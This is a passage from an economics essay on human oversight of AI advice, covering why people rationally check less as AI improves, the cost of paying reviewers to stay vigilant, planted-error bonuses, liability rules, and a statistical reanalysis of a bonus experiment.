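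The guarantee fails with three states. Suppose 30% of patients have a mild condition that treatment helps a little (worth 1), 60% have one that treatment makes worse (−3), and 10% have a severe one that treatment helps a lot (3). Leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The doctor's effort depends on entropy, with κ = 1. A free AI identifies severe cases without error but can't tell the other two groups apart.

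| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mild patients treated | 44% | 0% |
| Patients treated who are harmed by it | 1.4% of their group | 0% |
| Severe patients treated | 86% | 100% |
| Decision value | 0.364 | 0.300 |
| Effort | 0.244 | 0 |
| Net utility | 0.120 | 0.300 |

Decision value falls by 0.064, or 17.6%, although the AI never makes a mistake. Treating all the severe patients adds 0.043 and sparing the patients whom treatment would harm adds 0.026, but no longer treating mild patients loses 0.133. Without the AI, one investigation could find both severe and mild patients. Once the AI has found the severe ones, the benefit of finding the mild ones doesn't justify the effort of gathering enough evidence to avoid treating the wrong people. The doctor therefore stops investigating, and she is better off by 0.180 when the effort she saves is included.

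Here too, more informative advice can first worsen decisions and then improve them. Decision value falls to 0.332 if the AI's flag is available for a randomly chosen half of patients, and to its low of 0.300 if the flag is available for all of them. The value then rises as the AI gives full diagnoses for a growing share of patients. It returns to its original level when about 21% have a full diagnosis and reaches 0.600 when all of them do.

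Making advice easier to understand can also lead to worse decisions. *Does AI Help or Harm?* includes a version of its model in which interpreting the AI's output takes effort of its own. In one three-state example, decision value is 3.71 without advice and 3.47 when the advice takes no effort to interpret. When interpretation takes enough effort, the person ignores the advice and investigates as they would without it, so decision value returns to 3.71. Clearer explanations could therefore worsen decisions by making it easier to stop investigating, at least in problems of this kind.

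Advice is much safer when the task is to sort things into categories. With entropy costs, it never lowers decision value if every correct label is worth the same, however many categories there are. The marketplace reviewer earns the same for any correct label, so the AI's suggestions couldn't lower her average accuracy if she had entropy costs and could choose how long to look at each photograph.

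When labels differ in value, advice can make decisions worse only when there are at least four categories. In the paper's example, three important categories are worth 30 each and a routine one is worth 5. Without advice, the person ignores the routine category and focuses on telling the others apart. Advice that makes the routine category look more likely leads them to use it and put less effort into the important cases. Decision value falls by only about 0.6%, from 4.594 to 4.567, while effort falls by nearly half.

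### How large a rational loss can be

In the treatment example, decision value fell by 0.064 while the doctor saved 0.244 in effort. In Dell'Acqua's example, the recruiter lost 0.15 in accuracy and saved 0.20 in effort. The saving is larger than the loss in both examples, as it must be for a rational person with free advice.

Let G₀ be the value of the person's decisions without advice, and K₀ the effort they put in. With advice these become G₁ and K₁. A person who receives advice can always ignore it and do exactly what they would have done before, which is worth G₀ − K₀. If they choose something else, it must be worth at least as much to them:

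G₁ − K₁ ≥ G₀ − K₀

Rearranging gives

G₀ − G₁ ≤ K₀ − K₁

The left side is the decision value lost and the right side is the effort saved. Advice that saves no effort therefore can't lower decision value, and the loss can't exceed K₀, the effort the person would have made without advice. For someone with a stake of γ + β on each answer, accuracy can fall by at most the effort saved divided by the stake. The marketplace reviewer, with 1 cent of effort and a stake of 10 cents, could lose no more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Ten points is also the gap between her own accuracy and her acceptance threshold.

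The same reasoning applies to replacing an AI with a better one if the better AI's advice includes all the information in the worse one's, because the person could use only that information.

The argument requires that the person's beliefs are correct and that ignoring the advice takes no extra effort. Someone who overestimates the AI may lose far more than they save. The second condition holds with entropy costs, because doing the same investigation after receiving advice never takes more effort on average than doing it without advice.

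It can fail with some other measures of uncertainty. *Does AI Help or Harm?* gives a treatment example, using a measure based on squared probabilities, in which advice lowers decision value by 0.250 but saves only 0.118 of effort. The doctor ends up worse off even by her own reckoning, because the advice changes her beliefs so that the remaining evidence is harder to acquire, and she can't forget what she has read. This seems unlikely to matter much for a fixed procedure, such as reading a file from start to finish, since the time it takes hardly depends on the reader's prior beliefs.

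The bound offers a rough check on experiments. Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent about 11.5 seconds less per application with the 85% AI than with the 75% AI, a saving worth about 13 cents at their average hourly rate. Their share of correct decisions was one percentage point lower. If the $20 bonus rose evenly with accuracy over the 32 scored applications, that point was worth about 0.6 cents per application. The loss is far inside the bound, so putting in less effort would have been rational. It is harder to explain why recruiters with the weaker AI worked as long as they did. They may have cared about doing the job well or wanted good reviews on the platform, either of which would add to their stake.

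The bound applies only to the decision-maker's own losses. An employer with more at stake can lose far more than the saved effort is worth, and may then gain by paying the decision-maker to make that effort.

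## Paying people to oversee accurate AI

An employer who has more at stake than a reviewer can try to pay the reviewer to check more carefully. But careful checking is a burden to the reviewer, and the employer can't observe it, a problem economists call moral hazard. The employer has to pay for results instead, and can infer less about effort from results as the AI gets more accurate.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, named this difficulty in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025). According to a summary from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, their main result is that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rarer. A firm may respond by delaying a better AI, using it without oversight and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps its staff engaged.

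### Paying for correct answers

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. In their model, the AI's answer is wrong with probability ε, and a reviewer chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1. In their simplest example, a reviewer who chooses effort e catches a share e of the AI's errors, at a cost of e²/2. The reviewer corrects every error they catch and never changes a correct answer.

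A reviewer who earns γ for each correct answer can expect

γ × [1 − ε × (1 − e)] − e²/2

Each extra unit of effort adds εγ to the reviewer's expected pay and costs the reviewer e. The reviewer increases effort until the two are equal, at e = εγ, so an employer who wants the reviewer to catch half the AI's errors must set γ to 0.5/ε.

| AI error rate (ε) | Reward per correct answer | Average pay per task | Accuracy without checking | Accuracy at e = 0.5 |
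|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4.75 | 90% | 95% |
| 1% | 50 | 49.75 | 99% | 99.5% |
| 0.1% | 500 | 499.75 | 99.9% | 99.95% |

The reviewer's effort costs only 0.125 in every row. Most of the money pays for answers the AI got right by itself. At an error rate of 1%, a reviewer who never checks the work earns 49.50 per task, and one who catches half the errors earns 49.75, so only the extra 0.25 motivates checking. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, describe a similar effect in investment firms. Better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, so the firm has to pay more to get the worker to try.

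Spot checks don't reduce average pay, because an employer who verifies one answer in ten, and pays only for those, needs a reward ten times as large. Yin and colleagues prove that average pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/ε under any linear scheme, in which each correct answer adds a fixed amount. The proof covers any risk-neutral reviewer for whom each additional unit of effort is harder and finds fewer new errors than the last.

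Reviewers also respond to the error rate they believe, which may be wrong. If the true rate is 1% but the reviewer thinks it is 0.5%, the reward has to be 100 instead of 50. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models how these misperceptions affect whether a better AI improves the joint result.

### Paying for near-perfect records

A pay scale that gets steeper as accuracy approaches 100% is cheaper. Yin and colleagues' second theorem covers any scheme in which pay depends only on which answers were correct and never falls when more of them are right. Average pay for a risk-neutral reviewer must still be at least a constant times ln(1/ε). In the example the constant is 0.25, so the minimum per task is 0.58 at an error rate of 10%, 1.15 at 1% and 1.73 at 0.1%. The minimum also grows without limit as the error rate falls, but far more slowly than 1/ε.

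However, the proof assumes that a single pay scale must work at every error rate. An employer who knows the error rate can design a scheme for it. Suppose the AI is wrong 1% of the time, and the employer verifies a batch of 100 answers and pays a prize of 82 only if all are right. The reviewer's best choice is then to catch half the errors, which wins the prize 61% of the time. Average pay is about 0.50 per task, compared with 49.75 under the linear scheme.

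If the error rate falls to 0.1%, the employer can get the same effort for the same average pay with batches of 1,000. Pay per task grows without limit only if the number of verified answers doesn't increase as errors become rarer. The paradox is therefore less severe than the theorem suggests, at least for employers who can verify a lot of answers. But verification takes work, and a reviewer who does exactly what the employer wants still loses the whole prize 39% of the time, so anyone who dislikes risk would want extra pay.

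### Fines

Both theorems also assume that pay can't fall below zero, which economists call limited liability. But a penalty adds to the reviewer's stake just as a reward does.

At an error rate of 1%, the employer could pay a flat 0.375 per task and fine the reviewer 50 for each wrong answer. The reviewer would again choose e = 0.5 and lose an average of 0.25 per task in fines. That leaves the reviewer 0.125 per task, just enough to compensate for the effort. At an error rate of 0.1%, the fine has to be 500, but the employer's net payment stays at 0.125.

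A fine of 50 would cancel the flat pay from 133 tasks, and few reviewers could afford to take such a job. Dismissal can work like a fine for someone in a well-paid post, but only up to what the job is worth to them.

### When less checking is a failure

The employer's goal so far, catching half the errors however rare they are, is often a poor one. If a wrong answer loses the employer an amount L, effort e prevents an average loss of εeL and costs e²/2, so the efficient level of effort is εL, up to a maximum of 1. With L at 10, the reviewer should catch every error when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, but only a tenth of them when it is wrong 1% of the time. At the lower error rate, catching half would cost 0.125 and prevent an average loss of only 0.05.

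A decline in checking is a failure when the checking would have been worth the effort but motivating it would have added more to the employer's wage bill than it saved. Suppose the AI is wrong 1% of the time and L, the loss from each accepted error, is 1,000. Catching every error would take 0.5 units of effort per task and prevent an average loss of 10. But if the employer pays for each correct answer, a reward of 1 motivates only enough checking to catch 1% of the errors. That prevents an average loss of 0.10 per task and adds about 0.99 to the wage bill. Larger rewards also add more to wages than they save, so the employer offers none and the reviewer accepts everything.

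| AI error rate | Catching every error is efficient if L is at least | The employer gains from offering a reward if L is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 90 |
| 1% | 100 | 9,900 |

The range of losses between the two columns widens quickly as the AI improves. It can even make a worse AI more profitable. With L at 2,000, an unchecked AI that is wrong 1% of the time loses the employer 20 per task. With an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, a reward of 10 is enough to get every error caught, so the employer loses only 10. (Dell'Acqua's recruiters likewise spent longer on each application with the weaker of his two imperfect AIs.)

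Oversight is much cheaper when people know where the AI is likely to fail. Suppose an AI is wrong 1% of the time, and all its errors fall in a recognisable tenth of the tasks, where it is wrong 10% of the time. Paying people 5 per correct answer on those tasks alone catches half of all errors, and the payment averaged over all tasks is 0.475 per task instead of 49.75. Cachon recommends this kind of judgement in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, giving the example of a radiologist who knows which conditions the AI reads well. He also recommends making inspection quicker. In the numerical example, halving the effort cost would halve the reward needed, but the reward would still grow in proportion to 1/ε.

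The best policy may be to have no human check the cases the AI handles well. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people put in less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy in their analysis was to automate those cases and send the uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's prediction on the uncertain cases added almost no benefit.

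These calculations leave out what people learn from checking. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models staff who gain skill when they deal with an AI failure and lose it when they aren't engaged with the work. Suppose they gain ten times as much skill from each failure they deal with as they lose over each case they don't engage with. To keep their skills, they must engage with 50% of cases if the AI fails 10% of the time, and with 91% if it fails 1% of the time. An employer who may later need people to work without the AI therefore has a reason to pay for checking that finds almost no errors. This reason is weaker if people also learn by confirming correct answers, but it disappears only if they learn as much from correct answers as from failures.

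### Payment on planted errors

A less reliable AI keeps reviewers alert because it gives them more errors to find. Yin and colleagues propose that the employer plant errors to get the same effect. On each task, the employer has probability ρ of replacing the AI's output with a wrong answer. The employer already knows the right answer to these tasks and pays a bonus b whenever the reviewer finds it. Reviewers know ρ but not which outputs were replaced.

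A reviewer who exerts effort e earns an average bonus of ρ × e × b. Each extra unit of effort adds ρb, so the reviewer stops at e = ρb. The AI's own error rate doesn't affect this choice because the employer pays nothing for finding natural errors. Reviewers look for natural errors anyway, since they can't tell them from planted ones.

To get e = 0.5, the employer can plant errors in 5% of tasks and pay a bonus of 10 for each one found, or plant them in 1% and pay 50. Either way, ρb is 0.5 and the reviewer finds half the planted errors, so the average bonus is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 per task. The average is the same whether the AI is wrong 10% of the time or one time in a million. The reviewer's effort costs 0.125 per task, so they gain the remaining 0.125.

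Much of the saving comes from no longer paying for the AI's correct answers. A bonus for each natural error caught would also average 0.25 per task, but each bonus would have to be 50 at an error rate of 1% and 500 at 0.1%. The employer would also have to work out which of the reviewer's corrections were right, whereas with planted errors it already has the answers.

Labelling companies have long tested their workers by mixing "gold" questions, which have known answers, into the work. When workers have an accurate AI, an ordinary gold question is a weak test, because someone who accepts every AI answer will usually pass. That person will always fail a question for which the company has deliberately supplied a wrong AI answer.

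### What could go wrong with planted errors

Reviewers may learn to recognise the planted errors. Suppose the employer plants errors in 5% of tasks and pays a bonus of 10 for each one caught, but half of them are absurd enough to spot at a glance. Reviewers earn the bonus on these with almost no effort. Only about 2.6% of the remaining tasks contain a planted error, so effort on those tasks falls to about 0.26. The employer then pays more than before (about 0.31 per task) for half as much checking. If reviewers could recognise every planted error, they would have no reason to check anything else.

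Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real mistakes that the AI made and people later corrected. These look natural, but an employer may not have many of them. Altering the AI's correct answers provides a larger supply, but the changes have to be the right size. In a numerical answer, for example, a careful reviewer may reasonably accept a small error, while a large one is easy to spot.

Putting wrong outputs into real work also has risks. Reviewers will miss half the planted errors in the example, and the employer has to remove these before anyone acts on them. In a hospital, failing to remove one could harm a patient. Planting errors in 5% of tasks also means reviewers using a 99% accurate AI see about six times as many wrong answers as the AI itself produces. They may come to distrust it and overrule correct answers, which can't happen in Yin and colleagues' model.

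Yin and colleagues tested their method in simulations, with no human reviewers. One simulation used AI predictions and paid human labels to estimate approval of political messages after the 2020 US election. Another estimated how two properties of proteins were related. The method combined planted errors with a rule that sent people the items on which the AI's predictions were least certain. For the same precision, it cost about 80% less than the alternatives on the survey data and about 70% less on the protein data.

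The simulated workers chose their effort by the formula e = ρb, so these figures aren't evidence of how people would respond to planted errors. In one further test, the workers put in only 25% to 75% of the effort the designer expected, and in another they partly recognised the planted errors. The method still gave more precise estimates than the alternatives. These tests suggest that the method can tolerate some error in the formula, but they don't cover reviewers who behave altogether differently, for instance by quitting or sharing lists of known planted errors.

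### Liability for errors

A professional's stake may come from the law rather than pay. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, ask whether the user or the manufacturer of an AI should compensate people harmed by its errors. In their model, the AI predicts whether conditions favour a risky action, such as an intensive treatment. If the prediction is favourable, the user goes ahead unless her own investigation shows that the action would bring no benefit. Her investigation doesn't check the prediction directly, but it prevents some of the harm when the prediction is wrong.

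Suppose treating the wrong patient does 10 units of harm, half of patients wouldn't benefit from treatment even if the AI were right about them, and the investigation again costs e²/2. At an error rate of ε, the efficient effort is then ε × 0.5 × 10 = 5ε, or 0.5 when the error rate is 10% and 0.05 when it is 1%. A user who has to pay for all the harm makes the same calculation, so she chooses the same effort. If she pays for half of it, her effort falls by half.

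Obidzinski and Oytana show that full user liability also leads the manufacturer to make the AI as accurate as it should be. Users will pay more for an AI that spares them compensation claims, and a monopolist can charge them for the full benefit. The user's stake stays equal to the harm, and the effort required of her falls as errors become rarer, so the contracting paradox does not arise. But the user must be able to pay for any harm she causes, which was also necessary for fines to work.

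The result changes if users overestimate the AI's accuracy. A user who thinks the error rate is 5% when it is 10% chooses an effort of 0.25 instead of 0.5. Shifting some liability to the manufacturer directly reduces the user's stake, and so her effort. It helps only if its other effects outweigh that loss. For example, if users exaggerate the benefit of each improvement in accuracy, the manufacturer will spend too much on accuracy. Sharing liability reduces that spending, and users may then work harder because the AI is less accurate. Obidzinski and Oytana find no general rule that overestimation justifies shared liability.

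Users in this model can see when an AI has become more accurate, even if they misjudge by how much. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026), users can't see how much the developer has invested in accuracy, so the developer can't charge for it. Making users liable gives them the right incentive to check the AI but leaves the developer with no reason to improve it. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that user liability is worthwhile only if it gets users to check, and that developer liability is better once the AI is accurate enough not to need checking.

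Liability often falls on an organisation instead of the person using the AI. A hospital that pays for its doctors' errors has the right incentive to prevent them, but it still has to motivate doctors whose effort it can't see.

### Blame for overruling the AI

In these models, a harmful error is equally bad for the user whether she followed the AI or overruled it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, instead consider a decision-maker who suffers an extra loss for errors made by going against the AI's recommendation. Their main example is a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial.

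Suppose it is equally bad to jail someone who would have behaved and to release someone who goes on to commit a crime, with a loss of 1 in each case. The judge should release anyone whose risk of offending is 50% or less. If the AI recommends jail, and the judge would suffer an extra loss of 1 for wrongly releasing someone against that advice, the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 1 + 1), or about 33%. The judge then jails defendants with a risk between 33% and 50%, despite having enough information to tell that release would be better.

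McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the AI should recommend jail less often, or give no recommendation when it is unsure. Withholding a recommendation gives up some information but frees the judge to act on what they know. These changes reduce the harm but don't eliminate it.

Studies of medical blame suggest that the penalty for rejecting AI advice depends on what the AI recommends. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose decision had harmed a patient, and Tacconelli and colleagues later repeated the study in the US and Germany. In both studies, when the AI recommended standard care, participants thought it more reasonable to follow the advice than to reject it. German physicians, for example, rated following it at 6.03 out of 7 and rejecting it at 5.31. When the AI recommended nonstandard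 care, no group rated following and rejecting it significantly differently. A doctor worried about lawsuits therefore has the most reason to defer to the AI when it recommends standard care, which most doctors would provide anyway.

Lenience toward people who follow wrong advice also weakens the incentive to check. A reviewer who faces a penalty β for passing on the AI's errors chooses effort e = εβ, so halving the penalty halves the effort. But overseers don't always get lenience. A commentary in JOLT Digest describes social workers who can be blamed for ignoring the data if they overrule an algorithm and a tragedy follows, or for enforcing bias if they follow it and it discriminates. It also discusses a fatal Uber crash, after which prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, and argues that people lose attention when they monitor a largely reliable system. If people can't stay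 alert however hard they try, heavier penalties may do little to improve their oversight.

### Effects on wages and jobs

If careful work is too expensive to motivate, an employer may redesign the job so that it no longer requires care. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) models a firm whose worker always succeeds when careful but only sometimes when careless. A "good job" pays enough for success to make care worthwhile, while a "bad job" pays a low flat wage and accepts careless work.

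Suppose success is worth 10 to the firm, careless work succeeds 80% of the time, careful work takes the worker 2 units of effort, and careless work takes 1. Careful work raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points for one more unit of effort, so to motivate it the firm must pay the worker at least 1/0.2 = 5 for success.

Fahn and colleagues assume that AI makes careless work easier by more than it makes careful work easier. If AI lowers the effort of careful work to 1.8 and of careless work to 0.5, careful work takes 1.3 more units of effort. The firm must then pay 1.3/0.2 = 6.5 to motivate careful work, which is more than without AI, even though careful work has become easier.

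The table compares the outcomes for a worker who could get 2.8 units of value elsewhere.

| | Good job before AI | Good job with AI | Bad job with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for success | 5 | 6.5 | 3.3 (flat wage) |
| Firm's profit | 5 | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Value to the worker | 3 | 4.7 | 2.8 |

Before AI, the firm earns 5 from the good job and 4.2 from the bad one. With AI, the firm switches to the bad job, and both it and the worker are worse off than before. If the firm could observe effort, it would pay the worker 4.6 to be careful and would itself earn 5.4.

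A firm that could foresee this might prefer to keep AI out, but workers can often use it without permission. Fahn and colleagues cite a survey in which only about 40% of companies had bought official subscriptions to AI language models, but employees at over 90% of those companies used personal AI tools for work.

Better alternatives for workers help preserve good jobs. If the worker could get 5 elsewhere, the firm would have to offer at least 6.8 for careful work just to hire them. That is already more than the 6.5 needed to motivate care, so making the whole wage depend on success would not make a good job more expensive. Similarly, the reviewer's pay of 4.75 per task for catching half the errors is excessive only if the employer could have hired them for much less.

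Fahn and colleagues extend the model to a labour market in which firms advertise jobs and workers search for them. When good jobs become less profitable, firms advertise fewer of them. Workers then have worse alternatives, which makes the remaining good jobs harder to sustain. Total employment can also fall.

All this depends on AI widening the gap in effort between careful and careless work. Fahn and colleagues base this assumption on studies in which AI made acceptable work much easier to produce but did less for excellent work. An AI tool that made errors easier to find could have the opposite effect. If it lowered the effort of careful work from 2 to 1.2 and that of careless work from 1 to 0.5, the pay needed to motivate care would fall from 5 to 3.5. But the firm would have to pay 4 to keep the worker from leaving, so it would earn 6 from a good job instead of 5.

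## Paying a bonus for independent judgement

Holstein and colleagues propose raising the acceptance threshold by paying people extra for correct answers they work out themselves. In their experiment, such bonuses made people much less likely to click "accept". It is far less clear that the bonuses made people more accurate, because the published statistics overstate the evidence.

### The size of the bonus

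Call the bonus θ. A person who solves the task now earns γ + θ for a correct answer, which adds θ × P_H to the expected utility of solving:

P_H × (γ + β) − β − λ + θ × P_H

Accepting is worth the same as before, so the person accepts when

P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ × P_H − λ)/(γ + β)

Effort lowers the threshold and the bonus raises it. The two cancel when θ × P_H = λ, which gives

θ = λ/P_H

At this level, the average bonus equals the effort cost. For the earlier person, who is right 90% of the time and has an effort cost of 0.2, the neutral bonus is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. This bonus raises the value of solving from 0.60 to 0.80, above the 0.68 from accepting the AI's advice, which is right 84% of the time.

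This bonus suits an employer who cares only about accuracy. An employer who also counts the worker's effort as a loss should pay less. If the employer's stake is 10 and the worker's is 2, the best threshold is 0.88, and a bonus of about 0.18 produces it. If their stakes are equal, the best bonus is zero.

A single bonus also can't be neutral for everyone. With a bonus of 0.22, a faster worker with the same accuracy but an effort cost of only 0.05 would have a threshold of 0.975. That worker would redo the work of an AI that is right 95% of the time, and make more mistakes as a result.

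### The experiment

Holstein and colleagues recruited 180 US residents through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and assigned 60 to each of three groups. Participants had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each image they saw the AI's label, its confidence on a four-level scale from "very low" to "very high", and any bonus on offer. They could accept the label or choose to solve the image themselves, which opened a grid of the 16 categories and hid the AI's label.

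Holstein and colleagues picked images on which the AI was right only half the time, though it had been right on 67.5% of a larger test set. They used labels from six earlier annotators per image to estimate how well people would do. On ten images, people and the AI were about equally good. On another ten, the AI was right and people tended to be wrong, and on the last ten, the AI was wrong and people tended to be right.

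Everyone received £1 for taking part and could earn up to £1.80 more. The groups were paid differently for correct answers, and no one lost money for wrong answers.

| | Correct after accepting | Correct after solving |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 6p | 6p |
| Fixed bonus | 3p | 6p |
| Targeted bonus, AI confidence below 50% | 3p | 9p |
| Targeted bonus, AI confidence 50% or more | 3p | 3p |

To keep the maximum payment the same, Holstein and colleagues halved the basic reward in both bonus groups. Participants with the fixed bonus therefore earned no more for solving than those without it, and half as much for accepting. An extra group with a 3p reward and no bonus would have shown the effect of the lower reward alone.

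| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Advice accepted** | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| People and AI equal | 48.5% | 17.7% | 32.4% |
| AI stronger | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| People stronger | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| **Correct answers** | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| People and AI equal | 61.3% | 60.1% | 59.9% |
| AI stronger | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| People stronger | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
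| **Images completed** | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses reduced acceptance of the AI's advice most on the images where the AI was stronger, which is where participants should have accepted it. The fixed bonus reduced acceptance by 44 percentage points on those images and by only 7 on images where people were stronger.

Participants with the targeted bonus also reported a higher mental workload, about 0.4 points above the no-bonus group's average of about 4.2 on a questionnaire. The fixed bonus made almost no difference to workload. Holstein and colleagues estimate that the added workload explains 26% of the drop in images completed under the targeted bonus, but the margin of error is too wide for the estimate to be informative. The drop relative to no bonus could also be due to chance, though the difference in images completed between the two bonus groups is clearer.

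Speed matters if unfinished images are a loss. Multiplying images completed by accuracy gives about 16.3 correct answers per person without a bonus, 17.0 with the fixed bonus and 15.4 with the targeted one, even though the targeted-bonus group was the most accurate.

### Why the fixed bonus was too large

Suppose a participant is right 70% of the time when solving, and the effort of solving is worth 0.6p to them. With a reward and a bonus of 3p each, the threshold is

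0.70 + (3 × 0.70 − 0.6)/3 = 1.20

The threshold is above 1, so accepting the AI's label is never worthwhile, even when the AI is certain. The neutral bonus would have been 0.6/0.7, or just under 0.9p. The effort cost of 0.6p is a guess, but any value below 1.2p keeps the threshold above 1. The result is more sensitive to the person's accuracy. Someone who was right only half the time would have a threshold of 0.80 and should still accept the AI's most confident labels.

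Holstein and colleagues had tried to set the fixed bonus so that always solving and always accepting would pay the same. They assumed that people and the AI were each right half the time and that solving took 20 seconds an image, so someone who always solved would finish 15 images in five minutes. Always solving would then produce 7.5 correct answers and always accepting 15, so paying double for the solved ones would make the earnings equal.

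But participants with the fixed bonus got through almost 27 images, at about 11 seconds each, while solving most of them. At that speed, someone who always solved and was right half the time would earn about 81p, compared with 45p for always accepting. A reward of 5.4p and a bonus of 0.6p would have nearly equalised the two without changing the maximum payment.

The model predicts behaviour less accurately under the targeted bonus. On the same assumptions, participants should have solved every image with a bonus themselves and accepted the AI's label on every image without one. They accepted 10.1% of the labels on images with a bonus, which is close to the prediction, but only 45.2% on images without one.

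Under these assumptions, the targeted bonus also seems to have been applied to the wrong images. With a 6p reward and no bonus, the effort of solving an image leads a rational participant to accept advice from an AI less accurate than they are only when the AI's accuracy is between 60% and 70%. The targeted bonus applied only when the AI's confidence was below 50%, and a rational participant would have solved those images without it.

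### Solving in name only

A person can game a bonus for solving by reading the AI's label, clicking "solve", and entering the same label. The grid screen didn't show the label, but participants had seen it a moment earlier.

This brings back the original problem, because a correct answer now earns the same whether it was copied or solved. In the earlier example, suppose the extra clicks take 0.02 units of effort. With the neutral bonus of 0.22, copying an AI that is right 84% of the time is worth about 0.85, more than solving (0.80) or openly accepting the AI's answer (0.68). The employer pays an average bonus of 0.19 per task and gets the same answers as before.

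Holstein and colleagues measured how often participants chose to solve and then gave the AI's answer, which they call "gaming" and describe as an effortful detour to collect the bonus. The rate was 45.4% with the fixed bonus, 31.8% with the targeted one and 17.3% with neither. In the published paper, they also write that gaming gained participants nothing in the targeted group. That can't be right for the half of the images that carried a bonus, where copying a correct label paid 9p and accepting it paid 3p.

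The measure doesn't separate copying from honest agreement, because the final answer matches the AI's either way. A bonus also changes which images people solve. Without one, participants who agree with the AI have no reason to open the grid, so most solved images are those where the participant disagrees with the AI. With a bonus, participants also open the grid when they agree, so the measured rate goes up even if nobody copies.

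One participant described taking the bonus when they were "pretty sure and the AI backed it up". This was hardly cheating, since the participant had formed a view of the image before claiming the bonus.

The ten images where the AI was stronger are more informative, because the AI was right on all of them and so every correct answer matched its label. Participants with the fixed bonus accepted the label on 29.7% of these images but gave the correct answer on 84.1%. They must therefore have been right on about 77% of the ones they solved, although earlier annotators had found these images hard. The AI's label probably helped them, whether they copied it or looked at the image with it in mind.

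Their final answers on these images matched the AI's slightly more often than those of participants without a bonus, even though they clicked "accept" less than half as often. So reliance on the AI's answers didn't fall here. A fourth group, solving the same images without seeing the AI's labels, would have shown how often people agree with the AI when they work on their own.

### How much the statistics can bear

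Participants with the targeted bonus were one percentage point more accurate than those without a bonus. Holstein and colleagues report this difference as highly significant, with a t-statistic of 5.04 (values above about 2 are conventionally significant). They also report an effect size, d, of 0.09, meaning the gap is about a tenth of the typical variation between participants. These two figures are inconsistent, because with 60 people in each group, t should be about d × √(60/2), which is roughly 0.5. Chance alone would produce a gap that large more than half the time.

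The result isn't statistically significant even if we count every answer as a separate observation. Each group gave about 1,500 answers, and a gap of one percentage point between two groups of that size has a t-statistic of about 0.6.

The likely cause is the weighting. Participants completed different numbers of images, so Holstein and colleagues gave more weight to those whose averages were more precise. Each participant's weight was

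n/(p × (1 − p))

where n is the number of images completed and p is the participant's accuracy (or, in the analysis of reliance, the share of advice accepted). Someone who completed 25 images with 64% accuracy gets a weight of about 109, so 60 such people have a total weight of about 6,500. Some software treats the total weight as the number of people. The documentation for statsmodels, a statistics library for the Python programming language, warns that its weighted t-test assumes the weights add up to the sample size. A t-statistic of 5.04 with this effect size is what one would expect from about 6,700 people per group, close to the total weight. The paper's description of its method doesn't settle whether this is what happened, but the match is hard to dismiss.

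When recalculated for 60 people per group, the effect of the targeted bonus on accuracy is somewhere between a loss of about three points and a gain of about five. The one-point loss with the fixed bonus is equally uncertain. The experiment therefore can't support one of the paper's main conclusions, that the targeted bonus helped accuracy and the fixed bonus harmed it.

The gain of about 7.5 points on images where people were stronger is more promising, and it matters most for the theory. Its effect size of 0.25 implies a t-statistic of about 1.4, or about 2.3 if all the answers are treated as independent. The gain is suggestive, but it is one of several comparisons and rests on ten images, so it needs replication.

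The weighting also pulls the average reliance in the bonus groups towards zero. Before an adjustment that caps extreme weights, a participant who accepted one label in 25 counts about six and a half times as much as one who accepted half of them. With the fixed bonus, the overall acceptance rate of 13.0% is lower than the rate for any of the three kinds of image, which couldn't happen with an ordinary average. Averaging the three kinds equally gives about 48% without a bonus, 21% with the fixed bonus and 33% with the targeted one.

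Those drops are smaller than the published ones but still large. With 60 people per group, the published effect sizes for reliance (1.59 and 1.34) imply t-statistics of about 9 and 7, rather than the reported 133 and 97. The bonuses clearly changed how often people clicked "accept".

### When the employer can't see who solved

Outside an experiment, there may be no "solve" button, and clicking one is weak evidence that the worker solved the task independently. An employer could hide the AI's label and show only its confidence until the worker decides whether to accept or solve. That would stop workers from copying the label off the screen, but not from using a chatbot on their phone. It would also prevent them from checking the AI's answer before accepting it.

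Another option is to pay a bonus only to people who overrule the AI and turn out to be right. Copying the AI's answer then earns no bonus, but neither does careful work that confirms it. The bonus also gives people a reason to overrule the AI when they are unsure.

Prediction markets offer a neater version. *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) describes a scheme in which a trader who changes the forecast probability of the eventual outcome from p to p′ receives b × ln(p′/p), where b sets the scale of the payments. Suppose an AI gives its answer an 84% chance of being right, and a reviewer investigates and raises that to 95%. The reviewer gains 0.12b if the answer is right and loses 1.16b if it is wrong. If 95% is the correct figure, the average gain is about 0.06b. A reviewer who leaves the AI's forecast unchanged earns nothing, so the scheme rewards honestly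 confirming the AI's answer but not copying it.

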